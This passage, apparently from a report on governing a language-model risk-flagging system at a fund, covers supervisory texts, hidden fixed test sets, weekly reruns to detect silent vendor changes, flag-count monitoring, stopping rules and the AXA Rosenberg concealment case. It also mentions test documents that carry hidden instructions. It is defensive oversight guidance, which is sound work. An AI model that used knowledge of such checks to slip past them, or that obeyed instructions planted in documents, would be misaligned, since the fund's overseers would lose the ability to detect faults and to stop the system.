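Changing the system's permissions also requires a new approval. OCC (2026), the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's framework for its bank examiners, says that a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. If the example fund lets its system place the orders it now only suggests, the model and its test scores stay the same, but a mix-up of company names can then cause a sale before anyone reads the explanation.

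Known failures are the most useful entry for reviewers because reviewers can check for them. Developers tend to describe failures too vaguely for that ("may occasionally produce inaccurate statements"), so the validators should write this entry and attach real cases. They should also record any objections they still have. The owner signs separately so that later readers can see whether the owner approved the system against the validators' advice.

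### What supervisors require

Most of what financial supervisors have written about AI is guidance, and much of it concerns banks. Asset managers' binding duties come mainly from older, more general law.

| Text | Who it covers | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care under the US Investment Advisers Act | Investment advisers | Yes |
| US model risk guidance, SR 26-2 | Banks, mainly those with over $30 billion in assets | No |
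| US framework for bank examiners, November 2026 | Examiners of national banks | No |
| Singapore's AI guidelines, October 2026 | All financial institutions, including fund managers | No, though MAS can weigh compliance in its supervision |
| IOSCO's toolkit, May 2026 | Securities supervisors | No |
| UK senior managers regime | Banks, insurers and asset managers | Yes |
| High-risk duties in the EU AI Act | Listed uses, which do not include portfolio risk | Yes, for those uses |

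**United States.** An investment adviser owes its clients a duty of care. In a 2019 interpretation, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) said this duty requires an adviser to investigate an investment well enough not to base its advice on materially inaccurate or incomplete information. The duty applies whether the information comes from a junior analyst or a language model. If an officer sells a company's shares because of a false claim about its auditor, the SEC or a client may ask why it was reasonable to believe the claim. The approval file and the officer's notes would be the obvious evidence.

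SR 26-2 is not binding, even on the banks it addresses. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that failing to follow the guidance will not lead to supervisory criticism, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance also excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, which can take actions with some independence, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". If the example fund were a large bank, the guidance would cover the statistical model behind its VaR but not the language model that explains the VaR. The bank would still have to apply its general risk controls to the language model.

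The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic calculations "such as those found within spreadsheets". JPMorgan's 2012 VaR model would presumably still count as a model, because it applied statistical methods. But a firm that read the exclusion as covering all spreadsheets could exempt the kind that failed at JPMorgan.

When they issued SR 26-2, the agencies said they would soon publish a request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. As of early December 2026, they do not appear to have done so. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) has published a request that mentions agentic AI, but FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* shows that this request concerns examinations of banks' computer systems.

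The examiners' framework of 4 November covers some of what SR 26-2 left out. Its title, *Super Intelligence* (2026), is the US government's new term for AI in general and does not imply that a system is more capable than people. The framework creates no new requirements, and banks need not assess themselves against it, but a fund can still use it as a guide to what examiners might ask. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) points out that testing once before launch may not be enough when a model's answers vary or its vendor changes it, and that naming a reviewer is not enough if that person lacks the information or authority to step in.

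US regulators are asking banks what limits they put on AI agents, whether they can trace an agent's decisions, and how they would shut one down, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), which cites Reuters' unnamed sources. An asset manager should be able to answer the same questions.

**Singapore.** The MAS guidelines cover all forms of AI and come closest to describing what the example fund needs. They take effect in two phases. From 7 October 2027, firms should have clear board responsibility, an inventory of their AI systems and a way to assess how much each one matters. By 7 October 2028, they should also meet the expectations on testing, human oversight, monitoring, changes and third-party AI. A firm could therefore meet the first deadline without having tested any of its AI systems, so an officer should ask which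 phase a claim of compliance refers to. MAS plans to consult in 2027 on further guidance for agentic AI.

The inventory should record each system's approved uses, its training data and the people accountable for it, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026). A firm that keeps approval files will already have most of this information. For worked examples, firms can use a toolkit that MAS released in March 2026. Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* (2026) notes that banks, insurers and capital market firms contributed to the toolkit.

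**United Kingdom.** The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) launched the Mills Review in January 2026 to study how AI may change retail financial services. The review advises the FCA and does not place duties on firms, but the senior managers regime does. Under that regime, the FCA can take action against a senior manager personally if something goes wrong in their area and they did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The owner named in the approval file therefore has a strong reason to read the file before signing it.

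**European Union.** Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems the Act classes as high-risk. The financial uses on its high-risk list are assessing individuals' creditworthiness and assessing risk or setting prices for their life and health insurance. A system that estimates losses on listed shares does neither, so Article 14 should not apply to it. That could change if the firm also used the system to score loan applicants. According to the National Law Review, an amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for the high-risk uses on the list to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

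Older EU fund law is more relevant to the example fund. It requires managers of hedge funds and other alternative funds to keep risk management separate from portfolio management and to periodically back-test the models they use to measure risk. The separation is legally binding on these European managers, whereas large US banks have only guidance on independence.

The IOSCO toolkit discussed in the previous section creates no duty for the fund, but it may influence later national rules.

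### Retesting after a change

The fund approved one combination of model, prompt, documents and threshold. If any of these changes, even slightly, the test results no longer describe the system in use. For example, a developer may add "be alert to early signs of fraud" to the prompt as a clarification, but this could raise the number of flags by half.

The validators can check each change to the system against a fixed set of cases. Suppose they keep 200 cases with answers that analysts have agreed on, including 80 companies the system should flag. The rest include sound companies, accounts in which someone has altered the debt figures, documents with hidden instructions, and pairs of companies with similar names. The developers never see the set, because they would eventually adjust the prompt to suit it. The fund's contract should also prohibit the vendor from training on it.

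The validators run the old and new versions on the same cases and compare the answers one by one. Suppose the old version flags 64 of the 80 and the new one flags 60. The new version missed seven that the old one caught, and caught three that the old one missed. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as seven to three would occur by chance about one time in three, so the totals don't establish which is better. But if all seven lost cases involve filings in Korean, the validators have found a problem they couldn't see from the totals. The fund can keep the old version for Korean companies or have an analyst read their filings.

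A fixed set of test cases is more reliable for detecting that a new version is worse than for showing that it is better. If a newer model's score rises from 64 to 72, the gain may come from training data that includes what happened to the companies. The validators therefore also need cases from after the new model's training cutoff, and the fund should run both versions side by side for a few weeks before it switches.

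Sometimes there is no time for this, such as when a vendor retires a model with 30 days' notice. SR 26-2 allows urgent use before validation is complete, provided the bank tells users about the gaps and limits or watches the model more closely. The example fund could let the new version raise flags but withhold its suggested actions until the tests are finished.

Vendors also change models without telling anyone. To catch this, the validators can rerun the 200 cases every week. Suppose 2% of the answers, or four a week, normally differ from the stored ones by chance. If the fund investigates whenever ten or more differ, chance alone will trigger an investigation about once every two and a half years. If a silent update changes 8% of the answers, the first rerun after it has about a 96% chance of triggering an investigation.

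### When flags rise from 115 to 200

Fixed cases show whether the system has changed, but the fund also has to monitor the documents the live system receives, the number of flags it raises, and the later outcomes. Outcomes matter most but take up to a quarter to arrive, while the number of flags is available every day.

Suppose the system raises 200 flags in a quarter instead of the usual 115. If flags were independent, the quarterly count would typically vary by about 11, so a rise of 85 would be far too large to be chance. But flags cluster, so the validators should compare the rise with how much past quarterly counts have varied. They can also check before the quarter ends, since at the new rate the system would raise about 67 flags in the first month instead of the usual 38.

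The market could be the cause. With 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, the number of flags is 100 + 0.75 × the number of adverse events. Two hundred flags would require about 133 adverse events, nearly seven times the usual 20. That can happen in a crisis, which the officer would probably notice without the flags. A smaller shock could also produce 200 flags if sound companies begin to look weak, which raises the false-alarm rate.

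To separate the two causes, the validators run the old and new versions on both quarters' documents. Suppose the developers changed the prompt at the start of the quarter, and the four runs give these results:

| | Last quarter's documents | This quarter's documents |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 115 flags | 130 flags |
| New version | 178 flags | 200 flags |

The new version raises 63 more flags than the old one on last quarter's documents and 70 more on this quarter's. Switching from last quarter's documents to this quarter's adds only 15 flags with the old version and 22 with the new one. The new prompt therefore accounts for 63 to 70 of the 85 extra flags, and the market accounts for at best most of the rest. If the old version had raised 190 flags on this quarter's documents, the new prompt would have accounted for only ten of the extra flags.

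The validators should compare the lists of flagged companies as well as the totals. An increase from 130 to 200 flags could mean that the new version dropped ten old flags and added 80. Acting on the 80 new flags pays only if at least three are correct, since the break-even precision is 3.3%. The ten dropped flags may matter more if any of them were correct. Raising the threshold until the system is back to 115 flags would hide the problem, because the flagged companies might not be the same 115.

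This comparison cannot distinguish a change in the market from a change in the data. If the fund's news supplier adds a sensational website, both versions will raise more flags this quarter, just as they would in a real downturn. So the validators also need to count documents by source, check for missing and duplicate ones, and rerun the quarter without any new source. They can also check share volatility and the spreads on companies' bonds, which do not depend on the language model. If these have barely moved, a change in the market is an unlikely explanation.

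The contract should guarantee access to the old version for some months after each change, because the comparison requires it. If the new version has a later training cutoff, the result for this quarter's documents is safer to rely on.

Meanwhile, officers have to handle the extra flags. At 45 minutes each, reviewing 200 flags takes 150 hours, up from 86. Until the validators have an answer, the fund can send officers the flags that both versions raise and have analysts look at the rest first.

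A drop in flags needs as much attention as a rise, but is less likely to get it because officers are unlikely to complain about a lighter workload. If a feed of local newspapers fails and 300 small companies stop receiving any news, the system may show no warnings for them, and an officer could easily mistake this for a calm quarter. The screen should therefore distinguish "no warning found" from "no documents read".

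### AXA Rosenberg

In February 2011 the SEC issued an order against three firms in the AXA Rosenberg group, which used a computer model to manage money. The model predated language models, but the case shows what can happen when a firm has no independent check on changes to its model and the developers decide who hears about errors.

The model had one part that estimated shares' prospects, another that estimated their risks, and an optimiser that combined the two to recommend a portfolio. According to the order, the group began using a new version of the risk part in April 2007. The new version sent some figures to the optimiser as decimals and others as percentages, and the code did not convert them to the same scale. As a result, the optimiser gave too little weight to common factor risks, such as industry risk, which affect many shares at once.

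If an optimiser reads a company's own risk of 20% as 20 but an industry risk of 10% as 0.10, the industry risk will appear to be 1/200 of the company's risk instead of half. The optimiser will then readily concentrate the portfolio in one industry.

Nobody found the error for about two years, until an employee noticed it in June 2009. A senior official told colleagues to keep quiet about it and refused to have it fixed immediately. The group corrected it between September and November without telling clients. It told the SEC in late March 2010, after learning that SEC examiners were coming, and told clients in April. The error had cost more than 600 client portfolios about $217 million.

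During those months, clients asked why their portfolios were doing badly, and the group blamed market volatility. In 2009, almost any poor result could pass for a market effect. The group could have tested its explanation by comparing the old and new versions on the same data, as in the comparison for the 200 flags, or by doubling an industry's risk in a single fixed test case and checking whether the optimiser bought less of that industry.

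The group repaid clients the $217 million and paid a $25 million penalty, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. Its founder, Barr Rosenberg, later paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the securities industry. The SEC objected mainly to the concealment, and the group would probably have been in far less trouble if it had corrected the error and told clients in June 2009.

At the example fund, the developers must not control who hears about an error. Anyone who finds one should report it the same day to the validators and the compliance team, who decide whether to stop the system and whom to tell. They should then estimate what the error has cost clients. They need stored versions and output to do this, which is another reason to keep both.

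### Stopping rules and the fallback

The fund should agree before launch when it will stop using the system, while nobody has poor results to defend. After launch, a team that has spent a year building the system will find reasons to give it another month.

| Sign | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The system sends an order or uses data without permission | Once | Stop everything |
| The position file or a main news feed is missing | One day | Use the fallback for the affected holdings |
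| Answers to the 200 fixed cases change | Ten or more in a week | Withhold suggested actions until the validators find the cause |
| The number of flags is unusual | More than 57 or fewer than 20 in a month | Find the cause within five working days |
| The system misses adverse events | Fewer than 12 of 20 flagged in a quarter | Suspend the system and return to a shadow run |

An unusual number of flags leads to an investigation rather than a shutdown, because a crisis also produces more flags, and a larger share of them are correct. Switching the system off then would remove its warnings when they were most useful.

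The rule on missed events, which suspends the system if it flags fewer than 12 of 20 events, is a compromise between catching a decline early and stopping a good system by mistake. If recall is still 80%, the chance of a mistaken suspension is only about 1%. But if recall has fallen to 60%, the rule has only a 40% chance of catching the decline in any one quarter, and about an 87% chance within a year. Because a decline takes so long to show up in outcomes, the fund also needs faster checks, such as the e-value test for the risk estimates, which can run every night.

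Any officer or validator should be able to stop the system without asking the owner, but restarting it should require the validators' agreement and a written explanation of the cause. The fund should loosen a limit only at a scheduled review, and never in the week when the system has reached it. Credit Suisse raised its limits on Archegos after the client had exceeded them.

People will hesitate to stop a system if they have nothing to use in its place. The example fund could go back to its volatility screen, which caught 11 of the 20 adverse events with the same number of flags as the AI system. If the screen's flags save as much per event, it gains 86 position-points a quarter, compared with the AI system's 146. A full quarter without the AI system would then cost the $2 billion fund about $600,000, or less than $50,000 a week, which is a modest price for finding out whether a fault is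 real.

The screen works from prices, so it may warn later than a system that reads the news, and the true cost could be higher. The screen also has to work when the AI system is down. To test this, the fund should switch the AI system off for a day each quarter without warning officers, and check whether they can get the screen's list, reach the filings and make their decisions. If the fallback depends on the same position file as the AI system, a problem with that file will make both fail.
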